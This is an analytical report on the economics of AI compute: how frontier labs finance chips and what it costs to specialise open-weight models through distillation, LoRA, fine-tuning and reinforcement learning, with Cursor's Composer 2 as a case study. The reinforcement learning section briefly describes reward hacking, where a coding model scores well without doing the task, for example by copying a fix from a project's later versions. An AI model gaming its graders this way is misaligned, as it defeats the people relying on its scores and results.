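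Improving a general model can make it better at law, programming and medicine at once, whereas research on one type of flowmeter does little for the others. The leading AI labs' spending can therefore help them compete in markets that specialists might have had to themselves. AI labs also compete for a limited supply of chips, so the largest buyers can drive up the price for everyone else, whereas in Sutton's model one firm's research spending doesn't affect another's costs.

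### Paying for compute before the revenue arrives

Labs use their revenue to attract investment, spend that investment on compute, and use the compute to build and serve models that bring in more revenue. The two labs for which figures are available have repeated this cycle very quickly.

| Spending on compute | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $433 million | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone |
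| OpenAI | no figure | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | $50 billion budgeted for the year |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. Anthropic's other figures come from You, who found its spending growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50 billion figure in testimony, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend nearly $40 billion in a year, so it has almost caught up with OpenAI.

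In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of American computing infrastructure, which it could not have paid for from sales because its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, including $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and if they stop, the lenders can claim the chips.

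Chips lose value quickly and Anthropic had no long record of steady profits, so lenders wanted more protection. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest backed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without backing pays 8.5%. That difference comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the backed lenders are also repaid first. Google gave similar support to the data centres, where five projects borrowed another $15.2 billion.

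Broadcom and Google can justify these guarantees because they profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips. They have much less reason to take that risk for a lab that needs a few thousand chips.

Equity investment can also be circular. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes an April 2026 agreement under which Amazon would invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $20 billion dependent on milestones. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. The same exhibits cover up to $42 billion from Broadcom to pay Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest accumulates instead of falling due in cash, a rate that doubles a debt in about eight years.

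Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the frontier. That is reasonable for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, and the $4.5 billion of unbacked debt shows that some lenders would risk money on it directly. The conclusion may not apply to a lab with slower growth and no supplier backing it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they have much less income to borrow against.

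The leaders could also be wrong about their own growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, had reached $895.4 billion when it updated its share prospectus in November 2026. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts run for up to 20 years, and Anthropic expects to keep growing, but it must pay for much of the capacity even if it doesn't use it. Tully found that, in the earlier version of the prospectus, 70% of the $630 billion in seven large infrastructure deals was non-cancellable. If sales stalled, Anthropic would still have to make these payments and would have little left to spend on its next model.

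### How long contracts favour large buyers

Compute costs less under multi-year contracts than when rented at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year supply. This spending and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations were the two main reasons it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic bought the more expensive compute because demand exceeded the supply it had under contract, and it could afford to. A smaller lab that cannot commit for several years may have to pay short-term prices all the time.

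Long contracts also determine who gets capacity that has not been built yet. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, but it had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Developers can borrow to build because a tenant has promised to pay, so the tenant has often claimed the chips and buildings before construction finishes. Developers would find it harder to borrow against a lease with a startup that may not exist in five years.

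Large buyers also matter more than small ones to the companies that rent out chips. At CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, two customers accounted for 65% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and no other customer exceeded 10%. Epoch AI thinks the two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI.

A long contract can also protect a buyer from rising rental prices. According to Epoch AI, prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A rise of that size would add $48 million to the $160 million run in the worked example, unless the lab had already fixed its price.

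The leading labs can bid high for compute because they earn so much from each chip. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel (2026), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the basic cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at as much as $50 million per megawatt. A lab earning $15 million per megawatt would lose money at rents that Anthropic could pay comfortably. Patel estimates that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 will go to OpenAI and Anthropic.

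These limits can affect even a company with plenty of chips, such as SpaceX. Its AI business trains its own general models, yet in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of a second for up to $15 billion a year. The first data centre has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The most obvious explanation is that, for now, the chips were worth more to SpaceX rented out than used to compete. The original agreement let either side leave with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could change its mind.

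Even Anthropic does not have a secure supply of computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent it computing power, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Any of them could put its own needs first. Anthropic has spent years building software that moves work between different makers' chips, partly to reduce this risk. A smaller customer would face the same risk with fewer alternative suppliers.

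### Can smaller labs rent the rest?

Most AI compute was outside the five leading labs at the end of 2025, which seems to be evidence against the idea that a chip shortage keeps others from the frontier. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates and 90% intervals, in millions of H100 equivalents. The last column compares them with the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide.

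| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together, the five labs used about 38% of the 16 million chips in service. That total assumes that chips go into service three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running and the five labs' share was about half.

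The objection is right that enough chips exist. A lab with $1 billion a year to spend could probably find the roughly 57,000 H100s which that sum rents around the clock at $2 an hour, since they make up less than 0.4% of the world total. But it would still have to earn the $2 billion of revenue in the break-even example or persuade investors to cover the difference. It would also have far less compute than OpenAI, which devoted roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents to research at the end of 2025, about sixteen times as many.

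Much of the remaining compute is also in use. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's total, and they use much of it to choose advertisements and recommend posts. Other companies use theirs to run open-weight models, generate images or do research in biology and robotics. A lab can outbid some of these users, but it can't treat the whole 62% as spare. In April 2026, the biggest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion over the year, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand.

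The share of compute left for smaller labs may shrink. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, and such growth would run into the limits of chip production and investment. But even slower growth of this kind would leave smaller labs bidding for a smaller part of the supply.

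For now, the shortage affects labs mainly by raising prices, which adds much more to the cost of frontier training than to the cost of adaptation. The 30% rise that adds $48 million to the 10²⁶ run adds only about $4,300 to the cost of turning the larger Olmo 3 base into a chat model, excluding experiments.

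## How a specialised model is made from an existing one, and what that costs

Most specialised language models start as another developer's general model. A lab chooses a base model, gathers data and trains the model further on text from the field, worked examples or tasks that a program can score. Few projects need all three. The lab then tests the model and runs it for users. A fine-tuning run can cost less than $10 in computing, while training on a trillion tokens of new text costs about $300,000.

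### Choosing a base model

For a single task, it is usually easiest to start from a model that already follows instructions. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, the price list for the company's fine-tuning service Tinker, recommends this, and suggests base models for developers who want to do all the later training themselves. Base models take more work but have fewer behaviours left over from someone else's fine-tuning. Developers don't always have the choice, since some models, such as Qwen 3 32B, have no released base version, as Ettinger and colleagues note.

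Training costs depend on how many parameters a model uses for each token, which can be far fewer than it contains. Tinker charges $4.10 per million training tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. It charges $1.18 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion.

A cheap base model is a poor choice if it lacks a skill the task depends on. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a coding agent, a model that edits software by itself, must reliably write commands in the format its tools expect. A model that can't do this won't work as an agent, whatever else it can do.

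### Preparing the data

Each fine-tuning example pairs a request with a good answer. Experts can write these examples, but that is slow and expensive. Distillation is cheaper because a stronger model (the teacher) writes the answers for the model being trained (the student). If the teacher's weights are open, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

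Shen and colleagues, a small team at Ai2, used distillation to train a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. They produced their data as follows:

1. A program picks a random function in a codebase and tells the teacher that it has a certain kind of bug, chosen from a list of 51.
2. The teacher edits the code and then writes a description of the change, as a programmer would when proposing it to colleagues.
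3. The teacher starts again with only the description and tries to make the same change.
4. A program calculates what share of the lines in the first edit also appear in the second, and the developers use this score to select examples.

The student then trains on full records of the teacher's work, including its reasoning and commands. Earlier methods checked each answer by running software tests, so they only worked on code that came with good tests. Shen and colleagues found that stricter checking made little difference at the scales they tried. They argue that the student can learn how to interpret a request and find its way around a codebase even from a partly wrong edit.

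Generating the data and training the agent took 40 chip-days and cost about $2,000. Specialising a model in one codebase took about 8,000 examples and cost $1,300. Shen and colleagues estimated that their method cost 26 times less to match the performance of SkyRL, an agent trained with reinforcement learning.

In distillation, a student model rarely does much better than its teacher. Shen and colleagues saw only modest exceptions, and they expect frontier developers to need reinforcement learning because they have no stronger model to learn from. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that a student may also copy the style of its teacher's reasoning without learning to solve the problems.

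Belova and colleagues favour training examples that come from a structured source. In one medical project, developers used a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about things such as diseases and treatments. They followed chains of one to three links to produce more than 24,000 questions with worked reasoning, then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on them. This method ties the answers to recorded facts, but in many fields such databases are incomplete or don't exist.

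The content of the examples can matter as much as the training method. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge whether a chatbot prompt was safe. Teaching one model to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised its accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, but an equally long sentence with no content did not help.

### Continued pretraining on text from the field

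A lab can teach a model a large body of knowledge, such as case law or a language with little text on the web, by continuing its pretraining on new text. This adjusts all of the model's parameters.

The computing needed follows from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. About two of them process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for each token count. With 32 billion active parameters and one trillion tokens:

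6 × 32 billion × 1 trillion = 1.92 × 10²³ FLOPs

At 35% utilisation, that takes about 154,000 H100 chip-hours, which cost about $308,000 at $2 an hour. A cluster of 1,024 chips would finish in just over six days. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example costs about 520 times as much.

This estimate can be checked against Olmo 3. The larger version's two 100-billion-token runs after pretraining used 512 chips each and took about a day and a half, including merging and evaluation. That is roughly 37,000 chip-hours in total, compared with 31,000 from the formula. At the actual rate, a trillion tokens would cost about $370,000.

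Few fields have a trillion tokens of useful text. Training on ten billion tokens would cost only about $3,000, so finding and cleaning the text may well cost more.

The main danger is forgetting, in which training on field-specific text overwrites parameters that the model needs for other skills, including following instructions. Developers usually mix general text into the new data to limit the damage, which means training on more tokens. They may also have to repeat the fine-tuning that made the model usable.

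### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning also trains the model to predict tokens, but usually only those in the answers. It mostly changes how the model responds and which of its skills it uses, although enough examples can add knowledge too.

Fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes:

6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

That is about four chip-hours, or $8. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that 100 million tokens is roughly 20,000 to 30,000 examples, with a few passes through each.

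Memory is the larger obstacle to full fine-tuning, which has to store several extra numbers for every parameter, often at higher precision than the parameters themselves. It usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Full fine-tuning on a small dataset can also make a model forget what it learned earlier, according to AWS's *FFT* guide.

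### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduces the memory needed. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is called the rank, and α is a constant that scales the update. The product BA is the same size as W, but training adjusts only r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer.

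An update of rank 16 can only alter the matrix's output along 16 independent directions, so LoRA relies on specialisation needing fairly simple changes. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins.

LoRA reduces computation much less than it reduces memory use. Full fine-tuning performs three large multiplications for each matrix: one to produce its output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers and one to work out how the matrix should change. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller ones. Thinking Machines calculates that this leaves slightly more than two-thirds of the work, so the $8 job would cost a little over $5.

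After training, the developer can add the update to W, so the specialised model costs no more to run than the original, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains. The developer can instead keep the update as a separate file, called an adapter. One server can then hold a single copy of the base model and apply a different adapter for each customer.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models in September 2025, using ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA did as well on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it was applied to all the model's layers. On larger datasets, adapters with low ranks fell behind because they ran out of capacity.

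Two figures that Thinking Machines cites give a rough idea of where that happens. A neural network can store about two bits per parameter, and memorising typical training text takes at most about one bit per token. The 100 million tokens in the fine-tuning example would therefore need up to 50 million trainable parameters, which is close to what a rank-16 adapter has on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A trillion tokens would need up to 500 billion, far more than any practical adapter has. These estimates overstate the need, because a model can learn a skill without memorising its examples, but they explain why LoRA suits fine-tuning better than continued pretraining.

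Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity, because the score at the end of an attempt provides only about one bit of information, however long the attempt was. In one experiment, Thinking Machines used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits in total. Even a rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this result, since Tinker offers only LoRA, but other tests broadly support it. Baseten (2025) found that adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning on a clinical-notes task with up to 30,000 examples, by which point ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of sonar images, an adapter with 0.26% of the model's parameters did as well as one 16 times larger. Full fine-tuning showed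 no clear advantage either, but three runs of each version may have been too few to detect a modest one.

Some of the conflicting evidence may come from unfair comparisons. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) about ten times the rate full fine-tuning needs. Alderete and colleagues found that full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional rates when the models learned from verdicts alone. When they used the same search to choose the best rate for each method on one of their two models, the gap closed.

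Some differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning remain even when both are tuned fairly. Alderete and colleagues cite work on Llama 2 in which LoRA adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in code and mathematics. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning when learning from instructions but not in continued pretraining.

The evidence on whether LoRA limits forgetting is mixed. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that LoRA models "learn less but forget less". But in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally different ways, even when they perform equally well on the new task. They linked some of the changes specific to LoRA to forgetting. A lab therefore can't assume that a small adapter has left the model's other skills intact.

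### Fine-tuning services and their prices

A lab without chips can send its data to a fine-tuning service and pay for each token. The table compares prices for 100 million training tokens. The first row is the estimate above, and the second is from Huynh. The prices for Together AI, a cloud company, are from CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* as of May 2026.

| Option | Model | Method | Per million tokens | 100 million tokens |
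|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented H100 | 8 billion parameters | Full | $0.08 | $8 |
| Rented A100, an older chip | 8 billion parameters | LoRA | $0.09 | $9 |
| Tinker | Qwen3-8B | LoRA | $0.44 | $44 |
| Together AI | Up to 16 billion parameters | LoRA | $0.48 | $48 |
| Together AI | Up to 16 billion parameters | Full | $1.20 | $120 |
| Tinker | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | LoRA | $32.00 | $3,200 |

For the small model, Tinker costs about five times as much as renting a chip, but the customer does not pay for idle time. Huynh, who works for Beam, a company that rents out chips, thinks renting becomes cheaper once a lab keeps its chips busy 40% to 50% of the time. Huynh's prices for the 8-billion-parameter model imply about 20%. Services like Tinker are most useful for very large models. Kimi-K3.1-Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a lab would need dozens of H100s just to hold it in memory.

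Huynh reports that in July 2026 Tinker raised its training rates by about 10% and its rates for generating text by about 50%, attributing the increases to the cost of computing. The cost of reinforcement learning rose most, because it generates so much text.

OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning market. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI was recommending fine-tuning to businesses in 2025 as the "tailored option". In May 2026 it closed its self-serve platform to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to start new jobs, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Tessl attributes the withdrawal to better frontier models reducing the need for fine-tuning. However, Tinker has kept adding new open-weight models, which suggests that demand has not disappeared.

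### Reinforcement learning on scored tasks

Reinforcement learning is useful when it is easier to check an answer than to write a good one. It requires tasks, an environment for the model to act in, and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for Epoch AI, give a copy of Excel as an example of an environment. The task might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's table with a correct one.

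The model tries each task many times. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, it has nothing to compare and learns nothing. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A weak model may therefore need fine-tuning on examples first.

A model's size does not reliably predict how much compute it takes to specialise. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) tests a related method in which models learn from their own attempts. Qwen3-8B needed 1.6 chip-hours to make its attempts and 2.1 to learn from them. The slightly smaller Olmo-3-7B needed 9.9 and 4.1 chip-hours, almost four times as much in total.

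Long tasks cost far more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that an attempt at a frontier training task uses about 100,000 tokens, which would cost $1.50 at Grok 4's price at the time. A lab that makes 64 attempts at a task in each of five rounds would spend $480. Mechanize expected this figure to rise about fivefold within a year.

A smaller lab can do the same work more cheaply with an open-weight model. The attempts at each task add up to 32 million tokens. On Tinker, generating a million tokens with Inkling 2 Small costs $1, and training it on a million tokens of long text costs $3. Each task would therefore cost about $128, excluding the cost of reading inputs, and a thousand tasks would cost about $128,000.

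The tasks themselves can cost more than that. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so a thousand would cost $200,000 to $2 million. A simple copy of a website adds about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack can add $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, warns that open models will fall further behind if the best environments stay expensive and closed.

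Graders are also hard to get right. A model can find a way to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. A coding model might, for instance, look through a project's later versions and copy the fix. People who build environments told Barber and Denain that preventing this takes many rounds of revision. Grading is even harder in fields where no program can reliably recognise a good answer, such as much legal advice. Belova and colleagues describe a partial solution in medicine, which uses the links in a knowledge graph to check each step of the reasoning.

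One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer fine-tuning on examples, because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build. Shen and colleagues chose fine-tuning on examples for the same reason.

### Testing the result

A lab needs to know whether its model has learned the task or only the peculiarities of its training data, and a narrow test can easily mislead it. On test prompts from the same dataset as the training data, Alderete and colleagues' fine-tuned models, with 400 million parameters, beat a general model with 8 billion that was given only instructions. But on harmless prompts that looked dangerous, the fine-tuned models raised false alarms 27% to 66% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the general model. They were also 8 to 23 percentage points less accurate than the general model on prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

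The dataset also had a less visible flaw. Of its 1,964 test prompts, 219 also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with the opposite label. Alderete and colleagues removed the duplicates before scoring. If a lab had not checked for duplicates, its test scores would have partly measured how well the model remembered its training data.

Luck can also distort a comparison, because two runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different models. Alderete and colleagues repeated most of their runs 15 times. They cite a simulation in which comparing single runs missed about three in four real improvements and found a false one about one time in ten. Few smaller labs could afford to repeat a $300,000 run, although repeating an $8 one is easy.

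### Running and maintaining the model

Running a model can easily cost more than fine-tuning it. Together AI's *Pricing* page lists hosting on reserved chips as a separate charge, billed by the minute. Keeping one H100 available all year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500, more than 2,000 times as much as the $8 training run. For a model with few users, sharing a server with many other adapters can greatly reduce the hosting cost.

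tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which is cheap to create but expensive to keep up to date. An adapter only fits the base model it was trained on, so a lab that wants a newer base must train and test again. It therefore needs to keep its data and tests in good order.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

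The formula gives the cost of one successful run, but labs rarely succeed the first time. Ettinger and colleagues spent about nine days on the stages after base training for the larger Olmo 3, running each stage several times with different settings. Experiments took more than 91% of the computing in those stages. If they took the same share here, the total cost would be more than $3 million for the $308,000 run and still less than $100 for the $8 run.

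Expert data can cost far more than the computing in a small project. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and takes half an hour over each example, 10,000 examples cost $500,000. Distillation avoids most of that expense, but someone still has to check that the teacher model's answers are right. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including making sure they weren't using a language model to do the work.

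Staff costs are also easy to overlook. One researcher, two engineers and two advisers built the $2,000 coding agent with 32 chips. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, a week of their time costs about $2,900. The reinforcement learning projects that Shen and colleagues cite for comparison had nine to 15 authors, and a small lab may find it harder to assemble a team of that size than to get the computing power.

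## When a specialised model outperforms a general one, and for how long

Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, is a good test of whether a specialised model can beat the best general ones. It is built only for writing and editing software, and Cursor published a detailed account of how it trained and tested the model. But the model is large, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and Cursor was well funded. When Composer 2 came out, the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

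### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor had a commercial reason to want its own model. It sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which competed with it by selling their own coding tools. Cursor reportedly estimated that a $200-a-month subscription to Anthropic's Claude Code could use about $5,000 of computing. Cursor could not match that subsidy while paying full price for the same models, and The Decoder reports that its consumer subscriptions were already losing money.

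The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose among GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, three open-weight base models from Chinese labs. Cursor tested their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own private code. Kimi K2.5, made by Moonshot, came first on knowledge, and DeepSeek V3.2 came first on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. It ignored the models' scores as coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those scores so much.

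Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that users' agents have. To check whether the first phase was worthwhile, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

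Cursor used about three times as much compute for its own training as Moonshot used to build the base model, judging by Cursor employee Lee Robinson's estimate that the base accounted for about a quarter of the total (Digital Applied, 2026). By contrast, Ai2 used 157 times as much compute to build the larger Olmo 3 base model as to turn it into a chat model.

Robinson's figure allows a rough estimate of the cost. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2.5 and its base model on about 30 trillion tokens in total, which comes to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs at six operations per active parameter per token. Three times that is 1.7 × 10²⁵. On H100s rented at $2 an hour, this would cost about $28 million at 35% utilisation, or $97 million at 10%, which is more typical of reinforcement learning. Cursor may have paid less because it used newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic, but neither estimate includes experiments.

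Even a company of Cursor's size said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" when it announced a training partnership with SpaceX in April. Its researchers also give a technical reason for specialising. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, they argue that a model's weights can hold only so much, so devoting all of them to software should make the model better at it. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said of Composer 2, "It won't help you do your taxes." However, its base model was trained on a very broad range of text, and Cursor kept all trillion parameters. The argument about capacity may be right, but Composer 2's results don't let us separate the effect of devoting weights to software from the benefit of starting with a strong general model.

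### How much better Composer 2 was

Cursor used two public benchmarks and one of its own. In SWE-bench Multilingual, a model must fix reported bugs in open-source projects, and in Terminal-Bench 2.0 it must complete a wider range of tasks at the command line. CursorBench comes from Cursor engineers' working sessions. Its task descriptions are vaguer, with a median length of 390 characters, compared with at least 1,185 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. Its tasks are also larger. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench.

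In one CursorBench task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent has to search logs full of irrelevant warnings and trace the fault to a separate tool that converts the code before it runs.

The scores in the table are percentages. Where there are two, the first comes from Cursor's tests and the second is the developer's own published score. The exception is Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, where Cursor took the first score from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

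| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | $2.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 | $25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 | $15 |
| Kimi K2.5, the base model | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 | |

Composer 2 came close to the best general models for much less money, but it did not clearly outperform them. It scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench at a tenth of Opus 4.6's token price, while Opus scored 58.0% running in Claude Code. However, Anthropic published a higher score for Opus, 65.4%. Opus was also ahead on SWE-bench Multilingual, and GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 on all three tests.

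Cursor's model improved most over Kimi K2.5 on the test that most resembled its training. In Cursor's own runs, the score rose by 25.3 percentage points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. But its SWE-bench Multilingual score was only 0.7 points higher than the one Moonshot published for Kimi K2.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater skill with Cursor's own tools, which benefits people who use Cursor but wouldn't help anyone running the model elsewhere.

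Outsiders also can't inspect CursorBench's tasks, a common weakness of companies' private tests. Epoch AI republishes the scores but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard. In a note to a later version, Cursor disclosed that some data had been included in training and that the effect on the score was unclear. The note appears to be about the general model Grok 4.5.

### Composer 2.5 and the next general models

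Cursor released Composer 2.5 two months later. It had the same base model but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's *Composer* page shows that the company's own training now accounted for 85% of the compute, nearly six times as much as training the base model had used.

By then Cursor had made CursorBench harder, which lowered Composer 2's score from 61.3% to 52.2%. The results Cursor listed in early July 2026 show how much competing models had improved. Labels such as "Max" and "Extra High" indicate how much reasoning a model does.

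| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 Max | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| GPT-5.5 Extra High | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GLM 5.2 Max | 54.6% | $3.11 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 |

Less than four months after Composer 2 came out, GLM 5.2, a general open-weight model, had passed its score, and so had Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.7 Code. Both cost three to six times as much per task as Composer 2. Composer 2.5 regained the lead in accuracy over open-weight models but scored nearly ten points below Fable 5 Max.

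Independent tests gave similar results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a coding agent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 scored 65 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67, both at their highest settings. An average task cost $0.44 with the faster version of Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus 4.7. Composer 2.5 took 6.7 minutes per task, while Opus 4.8 took 8.8 minutes at medium effort and 17.7 at maximum.

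General models soon became cheaper too. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% on CursorBench 3.2 at $2.81 a task, just ahead of Fable 5 Max's 70.5% at $17.32. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench* (2026) reproduces these figures from a post that Elon Musk shared. SpaceX, which makes Grok, had completed its purchase of Cursor a week earlier, so it owned both the test and the winning model. Scores on different versions of the test aren't comparable, but $2.81 is only about five times what Composer 2.5 cost per task in July.

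The most expensive general models seem to have a larger lead on harder tasks. On CursorBench 3.1, Fable 5 Max scored about a third higher than GLM 5.2 Max. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a more difficult set of 74 tasks, Fable 5 scored 33.8% and GLM 5.2 scored 5.1%. The published chart has no result for Composer, which could trail Fable 5 by less than GLM 5.2 does. Still, a specialised model that looks nearly as good as a general one on routine work may be far behind on the most difficult tasks.

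Newer general models have improved unevenly across tasks. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering 11 fields, but judged it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). They considered Claude Fable 5.2 smart but too expensive for many tasks.

### Small models inside agents

Composer is a large model that handles a whole job. Another approach is to give small models the repetitive parts of a job and keep a general model for the rest. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia argued for this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They counted a model as small if it could run on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough for one user, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

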